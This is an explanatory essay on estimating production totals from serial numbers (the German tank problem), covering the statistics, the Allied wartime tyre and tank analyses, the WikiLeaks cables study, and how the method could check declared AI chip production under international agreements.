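# Serial-number estimation of enemy production and its analogue for AI chips

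## How a serial number can reveal a producer's output

Serial-number estimation is a way of working out how many items a producer has made from the serial numbers on a sample of them. Allied analysts made it famous in the Second World War. In early 1943, a unit at the American Embassy in London began to estimate German war production from the markings on captured equipment, first for tyres and then for tanks, trucks, guns and rockets (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947, *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*).

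In what statisticians call the German tank problem, an army has captured a few numbered enemy tanks and wants to know how many the enemy has built. *Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021) gives the textbook version, in which the maker numbers its tanks consecutively from 1 to an unknown total N. An observer sees k of them, the highest number seen is m, and the task is to estimate N.

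Suppose the army has five enemy tanks, numbered 9, 31, 38, 66 and 83. The enemy must have built at least 83. If it had built 1,000, the chance that five tanks picked at random would all have numbers of 83 or less would be about 1 in 280,000. The chance would be about 1 in 87 if it had built 200, and nearly 2 in 5 if it had built 100. So the highest number sets a minimum for the total and also makes very large totals hard to believe.

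The gaps between the numbers support the same conclusion. The sample is missing 78 of the numbers below 83, in five runs that average about 16. We have no particular reason to expect a much longer run of unseen tanks above 83, so a total near 100 is a sensible guess, and the standard formula gives 99.

Under the textbook assumptions, the other four numbers add nothing to that guess, but they help test the assumptions. If the five numbers had been 79, 80, 81, 82 and 83, the formula would still give 99, but that estimate would be unreliable. It would be more likely that the numbering started near 79 or that all five tanks came from one delivery.

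The method appealed to wartime analysts because their other evidence was poor, whereas the serial numbers on parts such as gearboxes came from the factories themselves. According to Ruggles and Brodie, analysts had been projecting German output from prewar figures or from guesses at how much equipment the German army's units needed. Secret reports contradicted one another so much that an analyst could find support for any output rate at any factory, and usually chose whatever rate seemed reasonable.

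### Why producers number their goods

According to Ruggles and Brodie, German manufacturers marked their equipment for two reasons. When equipment failed in the field, the markings identified the factory responsible so that it could correct the fault. The markings also kept spare parts in order. The army's technical publications listed ranges of tank chassis numbers to show which version of a part each tank needed.

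Makers still have these reasons, and in some industries the law adds others. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2013) says that vehicle identification numbers are meant to make information about vehicles easier to retrieve and recalls more accurate and efficient. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required identification numbers on tyres sold in the country since 1971. Its *Tire Identification and Recordkeeping* (2014) explains that the numbers allow buyers of defective tyres to be told about the defect. Clark and colleagues note that consecutive numbering also lets a mechanic see at once which of two tanks is older.

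All this makes it hard for a producer to stop marking its goods, but it is less clear that the numbers have to run in order. A maker can trace a faulty part using numbers in any order, as long as each part has a different number and the maker records where each one came from. Sequential numbers mostly save labour, because a recall notice or a parts catalogue can name a range instead of listing every item. A maker that abandons them can still trace its parts but has to do more bookkeeping, which is probably a light burden with a database, though it was a real one with paper ledgers.

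After 1940, German tank assemblers had to replace their names with arbitrary three-letter codes for security. But chassis numbers continued to follow their series, so an enemy could still use them to estimate how many tanks there were.

### Serial numbers, date codes, maker's codes and mould numbers

Here, a serial number is a unique number that the maker assigns to each item in sequence, although in everyday use the term also covers unique numbers that aren't sequential. A date code gives the week, month or year of manufacture, and everything the maker produced in that period shares it. A maker's code identifies a company or a plant. A mould or tool number identifies the piece of equipment that shaped the item, so thousands of items can share it.

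One label often combines several of these. The US rule for vehicle identification numbers, in eCFR's *Content requirements*, reserves places in a 17-character number for the manufacturer, the model year and the plant. For large manufacturers, the last six characters are a number "sequentially assigned by the manufacturer in the production process". The rule's example ends in 5G118341, which means model year 2005, plant G and number 118341 in the sequence. Someone who recorded these numbers from parked cars would have data for estimating a manufacturer's output.

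By contrast, the identification number that NHTSA describes for American tyres consists of a plant code, a size code, an optional code for other characteristics, and a date code for the week and year. It includes no serial number, so tyres of the same type made at the same plant in the same week can all have identical markings. A large collection of them would show which plants were active and when, and perhaps the plants' relative size, but there would be no highest serial number from which to estimate total output.

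Each German wartime tyre had its maker's name, a serial number and a two-letter date code. Having dates as well as serial numbers makes it possible to estimate the rate of production, not only the total. If a factory numbered its tyres in an unbroken series, and a tyre from the start of March has the number 52,000 and one from the start of April has 60,000, the factory made about 8,000 tyres in March.

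The same tyres also had mould numbers. Makers usually numbered the moulds for each tyre size from 1 upwards, so a high mould number indicated how many moulds a factory had used. Ruggles and Brodie report that analysts multiplied the number of moulds by the daily capacity of a single mould, which the analysts got from British manufacturers. This gave an estimate of the factory's capacity, which may be well above its actual output.

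### From wafer to server

Factories make AI chips on thin round slices of silicon called wafers, which move through the plant in batches called lots, commonly of 25 wafers. Machines build many copies of the same circuit on each wafer, and a saw then cuts the wafer into small rectangles called dies, each with one copy of the circuit. Some dies fail testing.

A packaging plant mounts one or more good dies on a base with the necessary wiring. For AI work, it also adds high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them, which is a stack of memory dies that can pass data to the processor very quickly. The finished unit is called a package. A package that does AI calculations is an accelerator, which is what people usually mean by an "AI chip". Accelerators go onto circuit boards, which go into servers, the computers that fill a data centre.

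More than one company may have a reason to number the parts of a single server, because several companies make and sell them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processor dies and dominates the packaging, while only three firms produce high-bandwidth memory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes some customers buying from a chip designer such as Nvidia. Others buy from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or from distributors and resellers.

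An estimate of chip output must therefore also state which stage of manufacture it counts, as must any official figure compared with it. An accelerator may contain one or two processor dies, and a common type of server holds eight accelerators. Some dies never become accelerators. The tank analysts faced a mild version of this problem, since engines and gearboxes had their own serial numbers and some were used for repairs.

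### Why a chip declaration would need an outside check

Official figures of that kind would matter if states agreed to limit or report their production of AI chips, but they have not done so. The United States and China made much narrower agreements in 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026), and in November they agreed on the principle that humans should stay involved in major military decisions by AI (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

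Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further by drafting a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, though they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each state would submit a register of its groups of AI chips with more computing capacity than sixteen Nvidia H100 accelerators. The register would give the chips' location, type, quantity and "serial or other unique identifiers where available", and states would update it at least every 90 days. The treaty would also require monitoring of chip production, from the fabrication of dies and memory through testing, packaging and assembly, and would allow a cap on annual output. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that six included some form of production tracking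 and two included production caps.

Such schemes rely on declarations, and a state that wants to cheat will declare too little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts from the possibility that some governments will see a strategic advantage in breaking the rules, which is why the others need ways to detect violations. Inspectors can visit every declared site and confirm every declared chip without learning about a warehouse that is not on the list. To notice missing chips, they need a figure for the total number that does not come from the declaring state.

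Such a warehouse could easily exist, given how little is known about where chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Epoch AI had located facilities for only 15% of the stock, though it was looking only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

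Two existing proposals would sample AI chips to check whether each one is where it should be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a verifier could check the locations and owners of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes tracing a random sample of exported chips through contracts, shipping records and the receiving facility's logs. A verifier could also use the serial numbers in such a sample to estimate the total number of chips.

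A serial-number estimate would be most useful where inspectors cannot count chips directly, either because the chips left the packaging plant before the agreement began or because the plant's owner refuses entry. If inspectors at every plant could record each accelerator as it left, the estimate would be little more than a cross-check.

### What the estimate depends on

The arithmetic with five tanks works only if, among other things, an outsider can discover the order in which the producer issued its numbers. The order need not be as simple as 1, 2, 3. The German series for the Mark II tank ran from 20,000 to 30,000, so a Mark II with the number 21,000 was one of the first thousand or so. Within each series, a central authority allotted bands of numbers to the different assemblers, who did not always use them up. An analyst who assumed that every number in a band belonged to a tank would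 therefore have overestimated production. Ruggles and Brodie describe how analysts found the pattern and corrected for it. If a chipmaker instead drew its numbers at random from a very long list, the highest number in a sample would reflect the length of the list rather than the chipmaker's output.

The sample also has to represent the producer's whole output. Aircraft tyres accounted for almost 60% of the first large collection of German tyre markings but only about 15% of estimated production, because so many of the collected tyres came from aircraft shot down over Britain. The analysts had to separate aircraft tyres from truck tyres before using the collection to judge the makers' relative sizes.

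For chips, the important case is items that the producer deliberately hides. Suppose a producer has built 100 tanks and hidden 40 of them. If the hidden tanks are scattered evenly through the numbering, five tanks drawn from the other 60 will still have a highest number of about 84 on average, and the estimate will still be near 100, which includes the hidden tanks. But if the producer hides the last 40 it built, the same method gives about 60 and misses them all. A secret stock of chips would show up in an estimate only if its serial numbers were mixed in with those of chips that outsiders can examine.

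The method works only if the producer has not arranged the numbers to mislead. The German tyre makers had not done so. They coded the dates to hide a tyre's age from customers, not as a wartime security measure. An analyst can partly check the other two assumptions against the data. For instance, once the wartime analysts had separated out the aircraft tyres, each major maker's share of the sample matched its share of estimated output. Deception is harder to detect this way, because a competent deceiver would make the numbers look regular. A chipmaker under a production limit would have a motive to deceive, and it would not need to discover the method's weakness for itself, because the German tank problem is a staple of probability and statistics classes, as Clark and colleagues remark.

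## The statistics of estimating a total from numbered items

The standard formula for the German tank problem takes the highest number in the sample and adds one average gap:

estimate of N = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

As before, N is the unknown total, m is the highest number seen and k is the number of items in the sample. The formula assumes numbering from 1 without gaps and uniform sampling, in which every item is equally likely to be drawn.

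Suppose an army captures four tanks, numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60. The 56 unseen numbers below 60 fall into four gaps of 18, 20, 1 and 17, which average 14. France (2026), in *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent*, argues that nothing distinguishes the unseen stretch above the highest number from the other gaps. The best guess for its length is therefore also 14, which puts the total at 74. The formula also gives 60 × 1.25 − 1 = 74.

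If the highest of k observed serial numbers is m, then m − k lower numbers are unseen. These fall into k gaps, so the average gap is m/k − 1. Adding the average gap to m gives the estimated total, m + m/k − 1. The same reasoning works for anything a maker numbers consecutively, including the moulds in a tyre factory.

### Deriving the formula from the highest number

A count of the possible samples leads to the same result. Write C(N, k) for the number of ways to choose k tanks from N. Under uniform sampling, all of these are equally likely. For the highest number to be exactly m, the sample must contain tank m, and the other k − 1 tanks must come from the m − 1 tanks below it. So the probability is

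P(highest number = m) = C(m − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k)

Clark and colleagues then work out the average value of the highest number, by multiplying each possible m by its probability and adding up the results from m = k to m = N. Two facts about C simplify the sum. The first is that m × C(m − 1, k − 1) equals k × C(m, k). The second is that C(k, k) + C(k + 1, k) + … + C(N, k) equals C(N + 1, k + 1). After some cancelling,

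average highest number = k(N + 1) / (k + 1)

In a sample of four tanks, for example, the highest number is on average four-fifths of N + 1. Solving for N with a sample of k tanks gives N = (average highest number) × (1 + 1/k) − 1. An analyst with only one sample doesn't know the average, so they use the observed highest number, m, instead.

If the enemy has five tanks and the army captures two, there are ten possible pairs. The highest number is 2 in one pair, 3 in two pairs, 4 in three and 5 in four. The corresponding estimates are 2, 3.5, 5 and 6.5, and their average over the ten pairs is 5. Seven of the ten pairs give a wrong estimate, but the errors average to zero. Statisticians call an estimator with this property unbiased.

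Another unbiased formula doubles the average of the sampled numbers and subtracts 1, which gives 79.5 for the four tanks. Caminati (2023), in *Serial number analysis*, points out that this method can produce a total below the highest number already seen, which is impossible. It is also less precise, with errors typically twice as large as the standard formula's for a sample of ten numbers. Lee and Miller (2022), in *Generalizing the German Tank Problem*, tried formulas based on the second-highest number and on weighted combinations of several numbers, and found that the standard formula did better.

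Miller, Sharma and Yang (2024), in *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories*, prove that no unbiased formula for estimating the total, N, can be more precise than the standard one. Their proof relies mainly on the fact that, once the highest number in the sample is known, the rest of the sample is a random selection from the numbers below it, whatever N is. The rest of the sample therefore holds no further information about N.

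In 1942 the mathematicians Alan Turing and Andrew Gleason discussed a version of this problem in a Washington restaurant: how to estimate the number of taxis in a town from a random selection of their licence plates, according to Simon (2023), in *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem*. The American statistician Leo Goodman published the estimator in 1952 in "Serial Number Analysis", and a second paper, on practical techniques, in 1954. A memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) credits Goodman with the minimum-variance unbiased estimators for series with a known first number and for series with an unknown one.

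### How far off the estimate is likely to be

The variance of an estimator measures how widely its results scatter from one sample to another. For the standard formula it is

variance = (N + 1)(N − k) / (k(k + 2))

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, gives the size of a typical error. It is about N/k when N is much larger than k and k is not very small. For four tanks out of 74, the exact figure is about 15, and N/k gives 18.5.

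The shortcut implies that doubling the sample roughly halves the error, whereas an opinion poll needs four times as many people to halve its error. It also implies that the error as a percentage of the total depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total. With a hundred serial numbers, the standard deviation is about 1% of the total, whether the maker has produced ten thousand items or ten million.

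An interval is often more useful than a single figure. Its lower end is m, the highest number seen, because the total N cannot be smaller. The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is the value of N at which the chance of seeing no number above m falls to 1 in 20. The chance that any one item is numbered m or lower is m/N, so the chance that all k items are is roughly (m/N)^k. Setting this equal to 1/20 gives an upper end of m × 20^(1/k).

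| Items in sample (k) | Estimate, ignoring the −1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20m | m to 1.82m |
| 10 | 1.10m | m to 1.35m |
| 20 | 1.05m | m to 1.16m |

For the four tanks, the interval runs from 60 to 127. This is slightly too wide, because the calculation allows for capturing the same tank twice. *Bayesian Estimation of the Size of a Population* (Höhle and Held, 2006) sets out Goodman's exact version, which runs from 60 to 125. So four tanks are enough to rule out a force of several hundred with some confidence, but the upper limit is still about twice the lower.

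If an analyst drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true total. This requires the k numbers to be independent. France uses the estimator to help a robot decide when it has reached the source of a smell, and warns that a slow sensor may measure the same puff of air several times. The sample then looks larger than it is, and the interval is too narrow. Ten tanks captured from one unit could cause the same problem if the unit had received them in a single delivery.

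### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis gives a probability for every possible total. It starts from a prior, the probabilities the analyst gave those totals before seeing any serial numbers. The analyst then uses the sample to raise the probability of some totals and lower that of others, which produces the posterior.

The simplest prior treats every total as equally likely, however large. Under this prior, observing four tanks with a highest number of 60 rules out totals below 60 and makes 60 the most likely total. The probability of a total N then falls as N rises, in proportion to 1/C(N, k), where k is the number of tanks observed.

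Höhle and Held show that the mean of this posterior is (k − 1)(m − 1)/(k − 2), which comes to 88.5 for the four tanks. The median is 75, almost identical to the standard estimate of 74. The mean is higher because the posterior has a long tail, with about a 1 in 5 chance that there are more than 100 tanks and about a 1 in 40 chance that there are more than 200. These large totals raise the mean but barely affect the median. The Bayesian 95% interval runs from 60 to 159, noticeably wider than Goodman's.

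The flat prior causes problems when there are fewer numbers. If the army has captured only one tank, numbered 60, the posterior probabilities must be proportional to 1/60, 1/61, 1/62 and so on without end. That series adds up to infinity, so the probabilities can't be scaled to add up to 1. With two tanks, the posterior has a median but its mean is infinite. With so few tanks, an analyst has to make an assumption about which totals are plausible, such as a maximum based on the size of the factories.

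Simon works through an example in which the true total is 20 and three captured tanks are numbered 3, 14 and 15. If the prior treats every total up to 35 as equally likely, the median estimate is 19 and the chance of more than 30 tanks is 6.6%. Raising the limit to 70 moves the median only to 20, but the mean rises from 20.4 to 23.6, and with no limit it is 28. So with three serial numbers, the mean depends partly on the choice of prior. When Simon adds nine more captured tanks, the range holding at least 80% of the probability shrinks from 15–25 to 19–20.

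A larger sample makes the prior almost irrelevant. Höhle and Held used 48 surviving account numbers, the highest being 1812, from the head office of an Irish bank that collapsed in 1885. The flat prior gave a mean of 1,850 accounts. When they instead built a prior around a figure of about 2,000, which they imagined a former employee had remembered, the mean rose only to 1,852.

### When the first number is unknown

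If a series starts at a known number other than 1, as the Mark II tank's did, the analyst can subtract the unused numbers below it. If the starting number is unknown, there is an unseen stretch of unknown length at both ends of the sample. The estimate therefore uses the spread d, which is the difference between the highest and lowest numbers, and adds an average gap at each end:

estimate of N = d(k + 1)/(k − 1) − 1

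Goodman published this formula in 1952. Clark and colleagues, who had not found it in print, derived it again in 2021. For the suspicious sample of five tanks numbered 79 to 83, it gives an estimate of 5 instead of 99.

This estimate is less precise. Miller and colleagues calculate that its variance is 2k/(k − 1) times as large as when the first number is known, which is always more than double. The formula also needs at least two numbers.

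Goodman tested the formula on furniture in the University of Chicago's Division of Social Sciences. The serial numbers on a sample of 31 pieces ranged from 83 to 2,787. The spread is 2,704, so the formula gives an estimate of 2,704 × 32/30 − 1, or about 2,883 pieces. Goodman's secretary then found the official records, and the true total was 2,885.

Some of that accuracy was luck. With 31 serial numbers and a total of 2,885, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 129, so 2,750 or 3,000 would have been an ordinary result.

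### Several factories with separate ranges

The total is harder to estimate when several factories each have their own range of numbers and the analyst doesn't know where the ranges begin and end. Miller and colleagues give the example of two equally large factories and a sample of four tanks numbered 5, 22, 114 and 124. If the gap between the factories' ranges is 100 unused numbers, all four tanks must come from the first factory, and the total for both factories is around 300. If the gap is 75, the last two tanks probably come from the second factory, and the total is around 60.

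Their procedure requires knowing how many factories there are. The analyst sorts the sampled numbers and cuts the list at the largest gaps, making one fewer cut than there are factories, so that each group stands for one factory. The standard formula gives the size of the first factory, assuming its numbers start at 1, and the formula for an unknown start gives the size of each of the others. If a group has only one number, the analyst estimates that factory's size from the ratio of total items to sampled items at the other factories. The total is the sum of the factory sizes.

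In the example, the largest gap is between 22 and 114. The estimate for the first group is 22 × 1.5 − 1 = 32, and the estimate for the second, which has a spread of 10, is 10 × 3 − 1 = 29, for a total of 61. This total is a good estimate if the analyst is right that the sample includes both factories, but a very bad one otherwise.

The procedure therefore works only when the sample is large enough to include at least one serial number from every factory. For five large factories of equal size, Miller and colleagues' formula gives a 48% chance that a sample of ten numbers will miss at least one factory. The chance is about 6% with 20 numbers and below 1% with 30. The sample size needed to be reasonably sure of covering every factory grows faster than the number of factories.

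Their simulations fit this pattern. They ran 10,000 trials for each sample size, with five factories and a total of 500 tanks. When the gaps between the ranges were large and the sample had only ten numbers, the typical error was greater than 500. Often the sample contained nothing from the first factory, so the procedure treated all the numbers up to those of a later factory as the first factory's output. A few more numbers reduced the error sharply, but increasing the sample beyond about 30 helped less.

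Once the sample was large enough, the size of the gaps in the serial numbers mattered less than one might expect. Large gaps are easy to find, and although small ones are easy to miss, a cut in the wrong place then adds few nonexistent tanks to the estimate.

An analyst who knows the gaps can estimate production more accurately. In a second set of simulations, Miller and colleagues assumed that all the factories were the same size and that the gaps were equal and known. For small samples, they report a mean squared error several orders of magnitude smaller than in the first set, even with fewer serial numbers than factories. Part of this improvement arises because they measured the error in the size of one factory instead of the error in the total, which accounts for a factor of 25 when there are five factories. The remaining gain for small samples is still substantial, which gives a producer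 a reason to keep its numbering plan secret.

### Testing for uniform sampling

All these formulas rely on uniform sampling, and Goodman's 1954 paper includes a way to check it, now known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The analyst sorts the numbers and plots the share of the sample at or below each one. If the sampling is uniform, the plot should climb roughly in a straight line. The analyst then measures the largest vertical distance between the plot and the line, and compares it with the distances that chance alone would produce.

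The Chicago furniture sample differed most from a uniform distribution near serial number 895. About 30% of the sample should have been below that point, but only about 14% was. Uniform sampling would produce a difference at least this large more than 31% of the time, so Goodman had no reason to reject the sample.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a sample is uniform. A blog post on Goodman's paper, *Practical Techniques in Serial Number Analysis*, describes simulated samples of 31 numbers drawn mostly from the low end of a series of 2,885. Over 100 runs, the estimated total averaged about 1,530, roughly half the true figure, yet 67 of the samples passed. The blogger used a cut-off from Goodman's paper that rejects a uniform sample only about 2% of the time. A stricter cut-off would have caught more of the skewed samples but also rejected more uniform ones.

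No cut-off lets the test detect that the newest items are missing altogether. The analyst does not know the true total, so the straight line has to end at or near the highest number in the sample, and the test can reveal unevenness only up to that point. If a producer has hidden the last 40 of its 100 tanks, a sample from the other 60 will pass the test as often as a sample from all 100 would.

### The leaked diplomatic cables

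A leak of government documents led to a much larger study of these problems. In November 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing more than 250,000 cables that US embassies had sent to the State Department. Outsiders did not know how many cables existed, so they couldn't tell what fraction had leaked. The cables had serial numbers, so Gill and Spirling (2015), in *Estimating the Severity of the WikiLeaks U.S. Diplomatic Cables Disclosure*, treated each embassy's output in each year as a separate series and estimated its total from the leaked numbers.

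They concluded that about 5% of all cables from the period had leaked, which would put the total at around five million. The share varied considerably between embassies and years. They tried the standard estimator, a Bayesian one and the maximum-likelihood estimator, which is the highest number seen. All three gave very similar results, so the choice of formula mattered little. This agreement is not evidence for uniform sampling, because all three formulas assume it.

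Gill and Spirling checked that assumption with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and used simulations to measure how well the test works. They drew samples of 5 to about 1,300 numbers from 25 distributions, one uniform and the rest skewed or humped to various degrees. With only five numbers, the test could miss even strong skews, and below about 100 it still missed some departures from uniformity. A mild hump in the middle of the range was the hardest to detect and took a sample of about 300. Their real samples averaged around 100 cables, so the test was adequate for a typical embassy and year but not for the smallest samples.

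They then simulated what happens to the estimates when the assumption fails. They made the chance of a cable leaking vary over a year in eight patterns, and ran 2,500 simulations of each pattern under each set of conditions. In some simulations, embassies wrote cables at a steady average rate, and in others they wrote them in bursts.

Bursts of writing had little effect on the standard estimator's accuracy. A busy week uses up more serial numbers, but each number still has the same chance of appearing in the leak. Changes in the chance of leaking reduced the estimator's accuracy more, and it was most biased when that chance fell during the year.

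The reason is that the estimate depends so heavily on the highest number. The larger of the two yearly totals that Gill and Spirling simulated was about 1,825 cables. In one of their patterns, a cable from the first half of the year has a 10% chance of leaking, and one from the second half has a 0.1% chance. With that total, the first half supplies about 91 leaked cables on average, and the second half supplies fewer than one. In about two such years out of five, nothing from the second half leaks. The highest leaked number is then around 900, and the average gap is only about 9 because so many first-half cables leak. The estimate is therefore about 910, half the true total, and the upper end of its 95% interval is well below 1,000.

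The reverse pattern causes little error. If few cables leak in the first half and many in the second, the highest leaked number will be close to the true total. Having few leaks in the first half raises the average gap from about 9 to about 19, but this adds only about ten cables to an estimate of more than 1,800.

A gradual decline falls between these extremes. If the chance of leaking drops steadily from 10% to zero over the year, the estimate will be about 8% too low on average. A sample of that size should have a typical error of only about 1%, so the analyst would be far too confident in the estimate.

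The direction of any bias in the sample matters as much as its size. Simon imagines that the army sent its older tanks to fronts where they were harder to capture. The sample would then contain few low numbers, which would have little effect on the estimate. A shortage of high numbers is more worrying and probably more common, since the newest equipment may still be in depots or on its way to the front when the analyst collects the numbers.

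Gill and Spirling also used dates to estimate the total, by fitting a straight line through the highest serial number observed on each day and extending it to the end of the year. If leaks stop in June but embassies keep writing at the same rate, the line still gives roughly the right total, while the standard formula gives half. In their simulations this method performed consistently well, although the standard estimator was more precise when sampling was uniform. The method instead assumes that output in the months without data continues at the same rate as in the months with data. If a producer doubled its output after the last dated item, the line's estimate would also be too low.

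## How the Allies read markings on captured German equipment

The wartime analysts also had dates to compare with their serial numbers, but they had to decode both. The textbook problem assumes that the numbers run from 1 to N, whereas the analysts in London spent most of their effort working out what the letters and digits stamped on rubber and steel meant. Once they knew how a factory numbered its goods, the estimate usually took only simple arithmetic.

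### The analysts and the estimates they replaced

The analysts worked in the Economic Warfare Division of the American Embassy, which dealt directly with British intelligence agencies. They were on loan from the State Department, the Foreign Economic Administration and the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency. Richard Ruggles completed a doctorate in economics at Harvard in 1942 and was in London with the OSS in 1943, according to the obituary and recollections in Economics in the Rear-view Mirror's *Harvard. Three generations of Economics Ph.D.’s. The Ruggles Dynasty*.

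The division also included the Enemy Objectives Unit, a small group of mainly economists who helped the American air forces choose what to bomb. In *Waging Economic Warfare From London*, Rostow writes that they asked how soon destroying each possible target would weaken German forces at the front, how long the effect would last, and whether the Germans could make up the loss from stocks or from finished goods already on their way to the army. These questions are hard to answer without knowing what each plant made and how much.

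Existing estimates were a poor basis for these decisions. Those based on the order of battle, a list of the enemy's military units, multiplied a guess at the number of units by a guess at the equipment in each. An analyst who overestimated the number of German divisions by a third and the tanks in each division by half would get twice the true number of tanks. Ruggles and Brodie complain that such models contained many unknowns, which analysts could fill in only by making unrealistic assumptions. Many of the resulting totals did not have the right order of magnitude.

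With enough information, the older approach could work. The Strategic Services Unit's *War Report, Office of Strategic Services* (1949) describes an OSS study of wartime oil consumption in Europe that combined the order of battle with five to ten thousand scraps of information from newspapers, trade journals, cables and broadcasts. When official French and Romanian statistics came out in late 1944, they differed from the study's figures by 3% and 4%. But oil consumption in those two countries was probably easier to study than arms production inside Germany, and the Unit had reason to pick successes for an official history.

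The OSS also estimated German aircraft production from the floor area of factories in aerial photographs, using American plants to judge how much a given area could produce. The embassy's analysts did not study aircraft markings, because the British Air Ministry was responsible for all estimates of aircraft production.

### Solving the tyre codes

British experts at the Ministry of Economic Warfare had recorded the markings on about 2,000 German tyres from aircraft shot down over Britain and supply dumps captured in North Africa. They had used the markings mainly to identify the manufacturers. They had too few staff to pursue the serial numbers, so they agreed to let a few Americans work on the collection. The OSS had already taken an interest in such tyres. *The Contribution of Economists to Military Intelligence During World War II* (Guglielmo, 2008) lists an OSS study called "Captured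 German Tires", dated 9 December 1942.

The analysts guessed that one letter of each tyre's date code stood for the month and the other for the year. In a large enough sample, the month letter should have twelve values and the year letter probably only three to six, so they could tell the two apart. To put the months in order, they sorted each maker's tyres by serial number. If the numbers rose steadily through the year, the month letters would appear in calendar order.

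For some makers the sample was too small for this, so the analysts looked for words or simple patterns.

| Maker | Letters for January to December | Origin of the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Dunlop | T I E B R A P O L N U D | "Dunlop Arbeit" backwards |
| Fulda | F U L D A M U N S T E R | Firm's name and head office |
| Phoenix | F O N I X H A M B U R G | Firm's name and head office |
| Semperit | A B C D E F G H I J K L | Alphabet |

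When a maker used the letters of a word to stand for the months, analysts who knew the letters for a few months could guess the word and work out the rest. In Fulda's code, as Ruggles and Brodie print it, U stands for both February and July, but analysts could normally tell from the serial number which month the maker meant.

The date code of the largest manufacturer, Continental, was harder to work out. The twelve letters it used for the months could spell Braunschweig, the name of a German city, but when the analysts sorted the tyres by serial number, the letters were scrambled. Perhaps Continental had numbered its tyres in one continuous series and assigned the letters to months in a shuffled order. That seemed odd, because its own dealers would then need a code book to read the dates. Or perhaps the letters followed the spelling of the city, forwards or backwards, and each month had its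 own band of serial numbers, but the bands were out of order.

The answer mattered for the estimate because separate monthly bands could have unused numbers between them. To settle it, the analysts looked at the gaps between neighbouring serial numbers in the sample. Unused numbers between the bands would tend to make the gaps larger and more variable where the month changed. Once the analysts had enough tyres, they found that the standard deviation of the gaps between months was no greater than that of the gaps within a month. They concluded that Continental had a single unbroken series and a scrambled code. This test could have missed a few unused numbers at the end of each month, but so few would hardly have changed the estimate.

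The analysts used outside knowledge to work out which year each year letter stood for. They knew that some tyre sizes, especially for aircraft, were new. Other tyres appeared to be the original ones on equipment that had its own date. Some companies' output had also fallen sharply in 1939 as they converted to military tyres, so the analysts could identify that year from the drop in the serial numbers.

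### From dated tyres to monthly output

Once the analysts had worked out the dates and the numbering, they could estimate each maker's monthly output. Five manufacturers made more than 70% of German tyres, and the sample contained about 1,400 of theirs. The analysts used these to estimate each of the five manufacturers' output in almost every month from 1939 to mid-1943. This gave about 270 monthly estimates, each based on only about five tyres on average.

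With so few serial numbers, it is hard to tell where one month's numbers end and the next month's begin. A single monthly figure would typically be off by about a fifth. The errors largely cancel over longer periods, because placing the end of March too late adds to March's output exactly what it takes from April's.

The other manufacturers had fewer tyres in the sample. Two of them together accounted for 10% of production, and the analysts could estimate their output only for scattered months in 1941 and 1942. For the last four, which accounted for the remaining 20%, the analysts gave round figures based on each company's share of the sample.

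The over-representation of aircraft tyres in the collection could distort these round figures the most. The shares Ruggles and Brodie give imply that an aircraft tyre was about eight times as likely as a truck tyre to be collected. Only three companies made aircraft tyres, so a simple count would have made those three look too large and every other maker too small. The analysts therefore had to separate the two kinds.

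The analysts also considered whether particular factories might supply particular fronts, which would distort a sample collected in Britain and North Africa. All the known German tyre plants appeared in the sample, and many German units had brought their equipment to Africa from Russia. They therefore judged that a plant's location made little difference.

Ruggles and Brodie put the first sample at about 0.3% of all the tyres produced, which looks like a mistake. The analysts estimated output in early 1943 at about 175,000 tyres a month, and at that rate the factories would have made more than nine million between 1939 and mid-1943. The sample of two thousand tyres would be about 0.02% of that. The small fraction had little effect on the accuracy of the estimates, which depends far more on the number of tyres sampled.

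The analysts had other reasons to trust the results. When they re-estimated a well-covered month from a random fraction of its tyres, the answer changed little. The estimates also showed output falling during the conversion to military production and then recovering to well below its peacetime peak, as expected when factories switch to larger tyres that are harder to make.

The first tyre report came out in October 1943. By then the method had proved useful enough for the Allies to start collecting tyre markings systematically. By July 1944 they had more than 11,000, enough for monthly production figures covering 98% of the industry. Some markings also gave the percentage of natural rubber in a tyre, which helped analysts work out how Germany was using its rubber stocks. While the first report was being prepared, Allied aircraft bombed one of the plants, and the serial numbers showed its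 monthly output before and after the attack.

### Tank chassis numbers

The analysts next assembled about 1,200 tank chassis numbers. Most came from captured documents, although the usual account is that soldiers copied them off captured tanks. A tank's log book gave its chassis and engine numbers, its date of manufacture and its assembler. Repair depots kept the numbers of every tank they repaired. Papers from divisional headquarters sometimes listed every tank in a unit.

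Documents were an easy source of serial numbers, but they could skew the sample. Many of the tanks on a unit's list might have come from one delivery, and a repair depot's records would probably include fewer of the newest tanks.

Unlike tyre makers, tank assemblers shared one series of serial numbers for each type of tank, and each assembler used its own band within it. When the analysts divided these bands into blocks of 100, they noticed that two models of the same type never shared a block. This kept the ranges in spare-parts catalogues to round numbers. German designs changed continually, and when a model ended partway through a block, the rest of that block's numbers went unused.

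If so, low numbers within each block should be more common than high ones. Ruggles and Brodie report how the sampled numbers fell within their blocks:

| Position in block of 100 | Mark I | Mark II | Mark III | Mark IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
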